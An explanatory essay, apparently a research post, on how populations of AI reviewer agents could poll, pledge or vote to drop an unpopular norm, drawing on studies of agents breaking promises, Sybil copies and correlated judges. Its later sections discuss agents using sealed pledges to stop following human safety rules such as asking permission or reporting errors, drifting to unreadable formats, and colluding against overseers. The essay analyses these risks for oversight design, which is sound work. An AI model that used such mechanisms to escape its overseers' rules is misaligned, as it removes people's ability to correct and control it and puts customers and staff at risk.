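In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed, as a remedy, a variant that pays the signers if too few people sign. Suppose the organiser promises each signer half a rating point if the pledge fails. Every opponent now has a reason to sign, even one that expects failure. If all 80 sign, the pledge succeeds and the organiser gives out no points. In Tabarrok's version, an entrepreneur offers the contract and accepts the risk of paying the signers because a successful contract earns a profit.

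If 60 reviewers' ratings rise by half a point as a reward the day after a pledge fails, everyone can see who signed, so the organiser would have to choose a reward that other reviewers can't observe. Supporters of the line might also sign just to collect the reward, and enough of them could push the count past the threshold with signatures they don't intend to honour.

Sealing the signatures resembles an information escrow, which the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described in 2012. An employee who fears being the only person to report a harasser leaves the complaint with an intermediary, who forwards it only when someone else accuses the same person. The pledge works the same way, with a threshold of 71 instead of two. An escrow can also silence people who would otherwise have spoken. If a reviewer that was ready to object openly signs a pledge instead, and the pledge fails, the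 group never hears the objection.

### Agents that read each other's code

Software agents could in principle do without an intermediary by publishing the code that decides their actions. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it acts, and the programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

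In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. If both players submit the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both cooperate and get 3. If one player switches to a program that always defects, the programs no longer match, so both defect and the switcher gets 1. Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, though cooperation would not be stable if the players simply chose their moves.

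Each reviewer could likewise publish a program that stops enforcing the norm if at least 70 others contain the same instruction. But this requires the reviewers to read one another's code accurately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked language models to predict whether each of 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the programs' names gave no clue to their behaviour, and 84.2% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code.

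Suppose each reviewer checks the other 99 programs for the instruction, with independent errors and 88% accuracy whether or not a program contains it. If all 80 opponents have published the instruction, each will count about 72 programs as containing it, on average, and needs to count at least 70 to stop enforcing the norm. By chance, nearly one opponent in four will count fewer and keep enforcing the norm. That leaves about 62 that stop, well short of 71. Software that counts signatures avoids these reading errors.

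Code can also mislead. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents write programs to play against each other, and agents told to deceive often wrote code that a judge model classed as a feint. A published program also reveals dissent immediately, because an instruction to drop the norm under certain conditions shows that its owner wants to drop it. The experiments had only two players, so they don't show how well members of a large group would read each other's code.

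Software agents have other advantages over people. A person who signs a pledge has to remember it and act on it, but an AI reviewer can authorise the software that delivers its ratings to discard any low rating the reviewer gives for a missing line once the pledge takes effect. The supporters don't have to agree, because the reviewer gives up control only over its own ratings. The software can also show all 100 reviewers the notice before any of them acts again.

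### Whether agents keep promises

Without such software, the pledge depends on the signers keeping their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models in six simple games for three to five players. In each scenario, the prompt told an agent what it and the others had publicly announced they would do, then asked what it would actually do. Nothing bound the agent to its announcement. On average, agents chose a different action in 56.6% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (68.2%) and Qwen3-30B least often (29.4%), with the other seven between 54% and 67%.

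The agents broke promises less often when doing so harmed others. In the public goods game with three players, each token in the common pot returns half a token to every player. An agent that announces five tokens and gives none gains 2.5, while the other two players lose 2.5 each. Agents broke their promises 38.4% of the time when they could gain by harming the group, and 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming it.

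A judge model read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most of that reasoning showed little or no awareness that the agent was breaking a promise, even though the prompt included what the agent had announced.

These figures probably overstate the risk for a pledge. The agents had not chosen their promises, and the prompt told them to maximise their own payout in games that often reward a breach. After a successful pledge, a signer gains by keeping its word as long as enough others keep theirs. One of the six games is similar. It pays each player three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice the player's own effort. If all the others keep a promise to put in an effort of 5, an agent earns 5 by keeping the same promise and 4 by cutting its effort to 4. An organiser would learn more from how often agents keep their word in cases like this than from the overall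 average.

Agents may break fewer of the promises that they themselves make, though the evidence is thin. In the contribution game of *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Qwen agents made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 of their 20 tokens, and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model.

Some promises fail instead because an agent's deployment doesn't allow it to keep them, as *Empty Commitments* (2026) discusses. A reviewer can't keep its pledge if its standing instructions require it to mark down missing lines, or if it starts each review with an empty memory, unless something else keeps the pledge on its behalf.

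### Letting software keep the promise

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing this. Six models played four games in which each player does best by not cooperating, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In one condition, players could delegate their decision to a mediator, a published rule that acts for everyone who delegates to it and whose actions depend on how many do. Each player proposed a mediator, the players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner.

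In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player has delegated, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If the other player has not, delegating and defecting earn the same. So a player loses nothing by delegating, just as an opponent of the sign-off line loses nothing by signing a sealed pledge.

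Tewolde and colleagues scored the results from 0, if everyone defected, to 1, if everyone cooperated. The average was 0.07 when the agents played each game once without help, and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partners. It was 0.70 with mediators, and 0.80 when the agents could sign contracts that required payments between players depending on what they did. Scores with mediators ranged from 0.24 for GPT-4o to 0.87 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

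Tewolde and colleagues also proved that these arrangements make cooperation stable among rational players, but universal defection remains stable too. Without Tabarrok's payment, the conditional pledge has the same limitation, because an opponent that expects nobody else to sign loses nothing by declining.

Agreement may be harder to reach in larger groups. At least one proposal won every player's approval in 70% to 90% of cases, with two exceptions, one of which was mediators in the three-player public goods game. A group of 100 would probably need someone to write the pledge for it.

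In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote their own contracts in a game that combines bargaining with moving towards a goal. The contracts ranged from those that compile to code to those in ordinary language, which someone has to interpret later. Contracts could improve cooperation beyond what the agents achieved by trading alone. If the reviewers' pledge were written as code, the code would settle when the pledge starts and who has signed, but it could miss low ratings that a signer gives under a pretext.

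None of these experiments involved a norm that the agents privately rejected, and no published test appears to have had agents sign a sealed pledge to stop enforcing such a norm. In a test like this, half of the groups could sign a pledge that relies on their word, and the other half a pledge that software carries out. The difference between the halves in low ratings after the notice would show how much of the pledge's effect depends on the software.

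### How many agents it takes to change a convention

The threshold of 71 comes from a model with invented numbers. The best measurements of critical mass in real groups of agents come from experiments on naming. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name, usually a single letter. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own recent interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a larger group. Even so, groups of 24 settled on a shared name, within about 15 rounds in three of the four models.

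The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one of two names and added committed agents that always used the other. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could convert the whole group, in most cases within 30 rounds. That number depended on the model and on which name the group already used, because groups strongly tended to settle on one of the two. The table uses the counts in the supplement to their 2024 preprint.

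| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn the favoured name | Committed agents needed to overturn the other name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured name without any committed agents. In a similar experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

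Agents don't punish each other in the naming game. The rules take 50 points from both agents when their names don't match. No agent sincerely values a letter the way the 20 supporters value the sign-off line. A committed minority can therefore pull everyone over to its name, since the others only want to match. The 71 in the reviewers' model is the number of opponents who have to stop before stopping is safe for each of them. The naming results can't replace that number, but they suggest that a group may return to its old custom after a successful pledge if the agents' model happens to favour it.

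The models in this study were all released by mid-2024, and newer ones may behave differently. According to one critique, the results can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which models repeat what they learned about such games in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds to this critique. Ashery and colleagues reworded the prompts and used random strings of characters as names, and the groups still converged and still favoured one name over the other. These checks make simple recall less likely, but they don't rule out every form of the objection.

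Group size matters too. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) recorded how likely four models were to choose each of two words for every possible memory of up to five interactions, which let them simulate very large groups without calling the models again. As groups grew, they became more likely to settle on one particular word, until the outcome was certain. With GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that chose "African" rose from 60% with three agents to 72% with ten and 98% with 100. With 1,000 agents, that choice was effectively certain.

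The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Groups could also reverse their members' initial preference. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" at first preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

Flint and colleagues did not include committed agents, so they did not measure how the critical mass changes with group size. But an organiser who tests a pledge on ten reviewers could see either custom win, while a group of 100 would nearly always settle on the same one. Running the trial with copies of all 100 is safer.

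Results from people are not a reliable substitute for such trials. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites controlled experiments from 2021 in which researchers predicted the tipping point from measurable features of a group. But in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), ten of twelve models formed conventions as people do, while only one reproduced the usual decline in contributions to public goods games. A threshold for dropping a norm depends on punishment and on willingness to make sacrifices for others, so it may not carry over from people to agents even if the spread of conventions does.

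### How a pledge can fail

#### Signers exposed too early

The software that holds the signatures stores every name, so a leak before the deadline would expose dissenters who have no protection yet. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, can reduce this risk. It splits a key into 100 shares, one for each reviewer, so that any 71 shares recover the key and any 70 reveal nothing about it. The key is hidden in a polynomial of degree 70, which 71 points determine. Each signer encrypts its name so that only this key can unlock it, then posts the encrypted name and its share through a channel that hides the sender, so nobody can read any name until the 71st share arrives.

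This does not stop supporters from signing in bad faith. Suppose 51 opponents and all 20 supporters sign. The count reaches 71 and the names are published. If the 51 opponents then stop including the line, the other 49 reviewers punish them, and each opponent loses about 5 points to gain 3. Having software carry out the pledge fixes this, because supporters that sign then lose the power to mark anyone down for a missing line. Only 29 reviewers could punish the opponents, who would gain more than they lost even with the false signatures.

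#### Counter-pledges

Supporters can also make pledges. If each of the 20 promises to give two low ratings instead of one, an opponent loses about 4 points even after all 80 have stopped, and no threshold is high enough to make the move worthwhile. The organiser can prevent this by counting only one rating per reviewer for each change.

Supporters could also circulate an open pledge to defend the line. Opponents might sign it to avoid suspicion, and it would contradict their sealed pledge. The sealed pledge should therefore state that it overrides any earlier public promise about the line.

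#### Broken promises

If some signers go on enforcing the norm, those who keep their word may lose by it. The organiser can allow for this with a higher threshold. If a share r of signers breaks the pledge, the threshold has to be at least

71 / (1 − r)

for 71 to keep it, on average.

| Share of signers that break the pledge | Threshold needed | Possible with 80 opponents? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71 | Yes |
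| 5% | 75 | Yes |
| 10% | 79 | Yes, but only if nearly all of them sign |
| 13.3% (the Qwen agents' rate) | 82 | No |

At the average rate of promise-keeping in Shi and colleagues' games, a promise without enforcement would be useless. A higher threshold therefore suits only agents that nearly always keep their word. Other groups need either a lower penalty or software that carries out the pledge. Reminding signers of their pledge may help some models, but others gave in more often when they could see their own earlier answer.

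An agent may also drop its pledge because someone tells it to. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that larger models, and models that reason before answering, drop a promise when anyone directly tells them to. Smaller models have the opposite fault and keep a promise even after the person they made it to has released them. Nearly all the models obey a bystander who reinstates a promise. A supporter could therefore undo part of a successful pledge by telling signers that the group has called it off. The paper's remedy combines a rule about who may release a promise with a ledger in which the agent records its commitments. For the reviewers, the rule could be that only a new sealed pledge can cancel the old one.

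#### The wrong threshold

If the threshold is 60 and exactly 60 reviewers sign, the pledge takes effect and each signer loses about a point by keeping it. The signers will probably go back to enforcing the norm, and supporters of the line will know their names. If the threshold is 81, the pledge can never take effect, and the failed attempts may persuade opponents that the line has more support than it does.

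One solution is to let each signer choose its own threshold. The software starts with everyone who signed, removes those whose threshold is higher than the current count, and repeats this until every remaining signer's threshold is met. Suppose 75 reviewers sign, 72 of them with a threshold of 71 and three with a threshold of 79. The software removes the three, and the pledge takes effect for the other 72. In Cashman's example, an open letter stalled at three names because neither of the last two people would sign before the other. If both had submitted sealed conditions under this procedure, the letter would have gone out with all five names.

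Signers that choose their own thresholds still have to estimate the penalty, and cautious ones may set theirs too high. If five of the 75 had asked for 79, the software would have removed them, leaving 70, too few to meet the remaining signers' condition. Two additional cautious reviewers would have made the whole pledge fail. The organiser can make such failures less likely by telling everyone how many low ratings authors have received for missing lines and what penalty each rating brought, so that the signers work from the same figures.

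## Inflated counts, dishonest organisers and rules that humans want kept

Private polls, ballots, published results and pledges all depend on counting the reviewers, and anyone who can start new reviewers can change the count. Suppose 80 of the 100 reviewers would vote to drop the sign-off line and 20 would vote to keep it. If one supporter of the line adds 61 copies of itself, the line is kept by 81 votes to 80.

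### Copies that vote

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. This is easy when the voters are agents, because a copy is just another run of the same software. *Hacking Moltbook*, a review by the security company Wiz of the social network for agents, reported 1.5 million registered agents and only 17,000 human owners. Anyone could register millions more with a simple loop. An owner with dozens of agents isn't necessarily attacking anything, but a poll of Moltbook's accounts would have given some owners far more votes than others. Some of the voters might not have been AI. According to Fortune (2026), Wiz's head of threat exposure wrote that the platform could not distinguish an agent from a person running a script.

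Copies do more damage if they can also rate other reviewers' work. Suppose a supporter of the norm adds 14 copies to the 100-agent model with a penalty of S = 10. Even if all 80 opponents dropped the norm, 34 of the other 113 agents would still punish them, and each opponent would lose slightly more than the 3 points it gains. So a supporter needs only 14 copies to make a joint move fail, compared with 61 to win a ballot. Opponents can inflate counts too. If 40 reviewers sign a pledge and an impatient one adds 31 false signatures, the pledge reaches its threshold of 71, and the 40 real signers each lose about 6 points.

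An organisation that runs all the reviewers can prevent this by listing the reviewers it started and giving each one vote. This is harder when the agents have different owners. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, suggest giving each person at most one root credential and tying every agent to a human principal (the person or firm it acts for). Others could then see when many agents have the same owner. They also suggest looking for clusters of accounts that behave alike. But no widely trusted body issues credentials for agents, and nobody can make the owners of self-hosted agents obtain them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) adds that biometric proofs of uniqueness, which work for people, do not work for software that anyone can duplicate.

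An attacker may hold many genuine credentials, so checking that each one is genuine is not enough. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists this threat. *SAGA* (2025), a security design for agents, lets only users register agents, so a copy of an agent shares the original's identity. Software that counts one vote per identity would then not count the copy as an extra voter, but a user who openly registers 61 agents could presumably still cast 61 votes. All these checks also create a record that links agents to their owners, and if it leaked, supporters of a norm could use it to trace dissenters.

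Counting one vote per principal removes the advantage of having more agents, but it can reverse the result. Suppose one firm runs all 80 opponents of a line and four other firms run five supporters each. The line stays by four votes to one, and the opponents still don't know whether 71 reviewers would stop enforcing it. If a single firm runs all 100 reviewers, there is only one vote, so there is little reason to poll the reviewers instead of asking the firm.

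Another option is to weight votes. In *Deliberative Curation*, new identities start with a minimum weight and gain more through work that other agents judge useful. If a newcomer's vote counts for a tenth of an established one, 61 copies add only 6.1 votes, and the supporters would need 601 copies to win. Someone who can cheaply create thousands of agents could still do that, so the proposal also includes registration costs and limits on how fast anyone can create identities. Weights can also hurt dissenters. If the reviewers' votes depended on their ratings, authors who had omitted the line would have lower ratings and so less say over whether to keep it. The organiser could instead count only reviewers that had joined before anyone announced the vote, but this would exclude genuine newcomers as well as late copies.

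*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a more complete system for agents with different owners. Each agent has one vote, whatever its reputation, and must put down a deposit when it registers, so 61 copies need 61 deposits. The deposits make an attack expensive but favour owners with money. A vote is valid only if 60% of agents take part, so an attacker can also use copies to block a vote. If 34 copies join the 100 reviewers, and both the copies and the 20 supporters stay away, turnout is 80 out of 134, just under 60%, and the vote fails. The proposers may try again only once, with a substantially changed proposal.

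Agents in AgentCity rank all the options instead of picking one. The system flags pairs of agents with unusually similar rankings and delays a proposal if a flagged bloc holds a critical share of the votes. This could catch copies, but 80 honest reviewers running on the same model might be flagged as a bloc too.

### A hundred agents, two opinions

Genuine reviewers can also agree for reasons that make their agreement less informative than it looks. Suppose each of n answers has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. Their average then has variance

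σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n,

while the average of m independent answers has variance σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between answers | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

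A hundred reviewers whose answers correlate at 0.5 count for about two independent judgements, and at 0.1 for about nine. Adding more reviewers barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent judgements can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. *Odds Law* (2026) derives this ceiling for voters who share blind spots.

Models that judge other models' work have shown correlations in this range. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors correlated at 0.391 on average, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of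 the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

Stronger models do not remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each picked the better of two responses at least 91% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but the three frontier models alone still gave the more accurate majority vote. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number summarises lost information and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

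These studies measured errors, which requires an answer key. Nobody has one for the sign-off line, so an organiser could only estimate how closely the reviewers' answers move together, for example by asking them about many rules. Agreement alone does not show where a view came from. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, had agents write reports from synthetic documents and combined the reports as if they were independent. As the number of reports per source rose from 1 to 32, the share of cases where the combined estimate's range contained the truth fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. Spreading a fixed number of reports over more sources closed the gap. If 40 reviewers object to the line because they all read the same complaint in a log, their objections are based on one piece of evidence.

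The count is still accurate for forecasting enforcement, however, because the critical mass of 71 is a number of agents, regardless of how similar they are. The organiser only needs to know how many different models and sources the objections come from when judging whether the line is actually useless.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) analyses a voting rule that gives each family of related models a single vote. The rule can improve accuracy when one family has many more members than the others, but not when the families are the same size. It suits questions with a right answer. In a ballot on a norm, it would hide how many agents are ready to stop punishing, as one vote per principal would.

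Correlation also makes the census less stable. If all 80 opponents run on the same model, an update to that model could change most of their minds at once, after a pledge has taken effect.

### Peers of the same kind

Agents may also agree with others because of the others' identity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions that each model had first answered correctly alone. Seven scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer. When the peers had no labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of cases. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt assigning the model to a group, and labelled each peer as a member of that group or another.

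| How the prompt divided the participants | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green, assigned arbitrarily | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

Models therefore gave in somewhat more often to their own kind, but the larger effect was that they resisted outsiders. Compared with unlabelled peers, neither the increase for the model's own family nor the decrease for humans was statistically significant. On this evidence, a supporter would gain a little influence by presenting its copies as relatives of the other reviewers, and a label as arbitrary as a colour would help it about as much.

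Dissent from outside the group could make the model more likely to give in to the majority. One right answer among the seven peers made no significant difference if the dissenter had the same label as the majority. When the majority shared the model's label and the dissenter did not, the model gave in 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% with no dissenter. A human who tells a group of AI reviewers that the line is useless might therefore strengthen their support for it, though the increase was smallest when the two groups were AI and human.

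Requiring the models to reason before answering mostly removed the effects and halved the rate for unlabelled peers to 6.7%. The models were fairly small (3 to 72 billion parameters), the peers did not respond to them, and each question had a right answer and took a single round. Soffer and colleagues recommend that agents commit to an answer before they see any peers. A private poll at the start of a discussion does this, and also keeps the reviewers' first answers from becoming more correlated than they already are.

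### Who runs the poll

Whoever organises a poll chooses the question, the timing and what to publish, and could invent the result. Wording and timing can sway the answers, as the votes on Rehm's expulsion law and the long discussions in Huang and colleagues' study showed.

An organiser can also mislead without saying anything false. Suppose exactly half of the 100 reviewers object to the line, and the organiser polls a random 20 of them. If it runs ten such polls and publishes only the one with the most objections, that poll will typically show about 65% opposed. A promise to publish "the result" does not prevent this unless the reviewers know how many polls there were.

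Checkable tallies can prove that the organiser counted the votes correctly, but not that it asked a fair question. The organiser could therefore post the question, the date and the list of voters before the poll, in a log that it cannot edit. Supporters and opponents could each write a version of the question, and the organiser could put each version to half of the reviewers and publish both results.

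The obvious candidate for organiser is the human operator. It has the logs, can question every reviewer and can act on what it learns by changing how the scheduler treats ratings. But it may have introduced the line itself and not want to hear that it is useless. The reviewers also cannot check what the operator does outside the messages it shows them. If several companies run the reviewers, there may be no single operator with the authority to organise a poll for all of them.

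An outside auditor has less reason to defend the line. But an auditor paid by the operator may want to please it, and one without access to the ballot software has to trust what the operator supplies. Ruan and Zhang's design includes a human panel that judges disputes and can amend the system's basic rules. The panel doesn't run polls, but its restrictions would suit an auditor. At least five members must take part in a decision, nobody whose account is linked to a participating agent may judge, and no member may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same kind. A two-thirds majority of the panel can take away a member's deposit. The panel also sees the voting record, so an auditor modelled on it could identify dissenters unless the ballots were anonymous.

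The reviewers could instead elect one of their own to run the poll, which might make the others more willing to trust it. But under an unpopular norm, a candidate that promises to question the line is already dissenting openly, so the winner is likely to be a reviewer that has praised the line. If the winner runs on the same model as the voters, it may also share their blind spots when it writes the question. Most importantly, an election does not remove the operator's power, because the operator still controls the elected agent's prompt and the software that carries its messages.

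Ruan and Zhang leave the election of clerk agents to future work. For now, the system provides the clerks, which register members, run debates, present evidence and turn decisions into code, but cannot propose rules, vote or hold deposits. The clerk that writes the code has no discretion, and a separate program rejects any code that differs from what the voters approved. *Governance by Design* (2026) proposes a court-like institution that also hears appeals, so that a wrongly punished agent has some recourse. The reviewers could use such appeals to challenge a low rating that a supporter gave for a made-up reason.

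For a single company's reviewers, it is probably most practical for the operator to run the poll while an outsider holds the pre-registered question and a sealed copy of the answers. The outsider can then detect an invented result without organising the poll.

### When agents dislike a rule that humans want

Suppose the rule requires reviewers to get a person's permission before they change a live database, and 80 of the 100 privately think it wastes time. Anything that could end the sign-off line would work just as well against this rule. Each opponent gains 3 points by dropping it, while a mistaken change harms customers and staff who have no vote.

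A rule that agents must report their own errors has the same structure, and so does a rule that they must write in plain English. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may drift from ordinary language towards more efficient formats that people can't read. Following a plain-English rule takes every agent some effort and mostly benefits the humans who monitor them. Most agents might well vote to abolish it in a private poll.

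Agents may also not know what a rule is for. The reviewers believe that nobody reads the sign-off line, but a customer's compliance software might start to depend on it. The reviewers' private answers are weak evidence of whether the line is useful to people they never deal with.

#### Telling the overseers first

An organiser can show the result to the people responsible for the system first and publish it to the agents later, but it can't take back a published result. If the penalty is low, publishing the result can be enough to end the norm. If the overseers see it first, they have time to find out whether the norm serves a purpose and, if it does, to explain it or have software enforce it.

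Overseers would also learn how many agents follow a rule only to avoid penalties, which they could not see from the agents' behaviour. If 80 of 100 agents ask permission before changing a database only because the others would otherwise penalise them, they may break the rule when working alone or in a group with fewer enforcers. The overseers could then make the database itself refuse any change without a person's approval.

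Private dissent can also help overseers. Soffer and colleagues cite investigations of the 2026 Hugging Face hacking incident, in which AI agents called themselves "the swarm" and faced strong pressure to conform to the group's emerging norms. If some members of such a group privately object, overseers could find out by asking members confidentially. Announcing the result to the group, however, might expose the objectors or help the other agents coordinate against the overseers.

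#### Telling the agents

If only the overseers see the results, they can hide them, and a useless rule can survive indefinitely even though the organiser knows most agents reject it. People in charge of a rule may also misjudge the harm it does, and the agents that apply it every day may be the first to notice.

Agents also need some reason to answer honestly. If the reviewers learn from their logs that objections led only to closer monitoring or retraining, they may start telling the organiser that they like the rule. They would then be falsifying their preferences to the overseers as well as to their peers, and the overseers would lose the early warning. Ruan and Zhang also cite research finding that people follow rules more closely when they have made the rules themselves than when someone else imposes identical ones. It is less clear whether this holds for language-model agents, but if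 it does, even a rule that humans insist on may last longer if the agents have had a say in it.

A reasonable compromise is to tell the overseers first and give them a deadline, perhaps two weeks. By then they must either let the organiser publish the count or mark the rule as protected and give the agents a reason. The agents learn the outcome either way, and the overseers cannot suppress a result by doing nothing. If the reason is confidential, as it might be for a rule that guards against attacks, an outside auditor could confirm that a reason exists.

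#### What agents may repeal

Most proposals for governing agent groups give humans control of the basic rules, but they differ in how much they leave to the agents. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) includes rules from the host platform in its definition of an agent society. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) aims for rules under which self-interested agents produce outcomes that a human society can accept. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), an optimisation process searches for a prioritised list of plain-language rules that keeps the simulated society stable, and the agents do not vote on it.

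AgentCity divides the rules into layers. Humans write the foundational layer, which no agent can change, and in the current version they also write the procedures for making laws. Agents make laws about their tasks, budgets and deadlines. Software checks each law before it takes effect and rejects any that breaks the foundational rules. For the reviewers, the rules on asking permission and reporting errors would go in the foundational layer, and the agents would set the sign-off line. These are specifications rather than findings, since Ruan and Zhang had not yet chosen the main model for their pre-registered experiment.

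The agents in Rehm's fishery have more freedom because they can also repeal any law by name. Voters see the results of the trial run and a one-sentence summary that the model wrote. A trial run may be a poor guide to the effects of repealing a safeguard. If no agent has made an error that round, dropping the rule about reporting errors would change nothing in the test, so the repeal would look harmless.

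None of these proposals appears to specify who should be told first that most agents privately reject a rule. They do suggest limiting the damage by deciding in advance which rules the agents may end. The organiser would poll agents about every rule, protected or not, but its ballot and pledge software would accept only those rules. This matters most for sealed pledges, because 71 agents that secretly pledge to stop following a safety rule are colluding against their overseers. The sealed signatures protect signers from their peers, and the overseers should at least know which rules are open to pledges.

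Protected lists can also fail, because an operator could protect everything, including the sign-off line, and abolish the mechanism without saying so. The overseers could limit this by requiring a written reason for each protected rule and an annual review by someone who did not write it.

For rules that fall between the two groups, a higher threshold may be better than a ban. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models that had to approve or reject cases. Setting the approval threshold according to how harmful each kind of error was, instead of using a simple majority, reduced the total loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on the paper's scale. Dropping a useful safeguard probably does more harm than keeping a useless line, so a group might require 80% of votes to repeal the safeguard and 51% to repeal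 the line. But a higher threshold protects mainly against mistakes that reviewers make independently. If the reviewers all run on one model, and that model undervalues asking permission, 95% of them may vote against a rule that requires it as easily as 51%.
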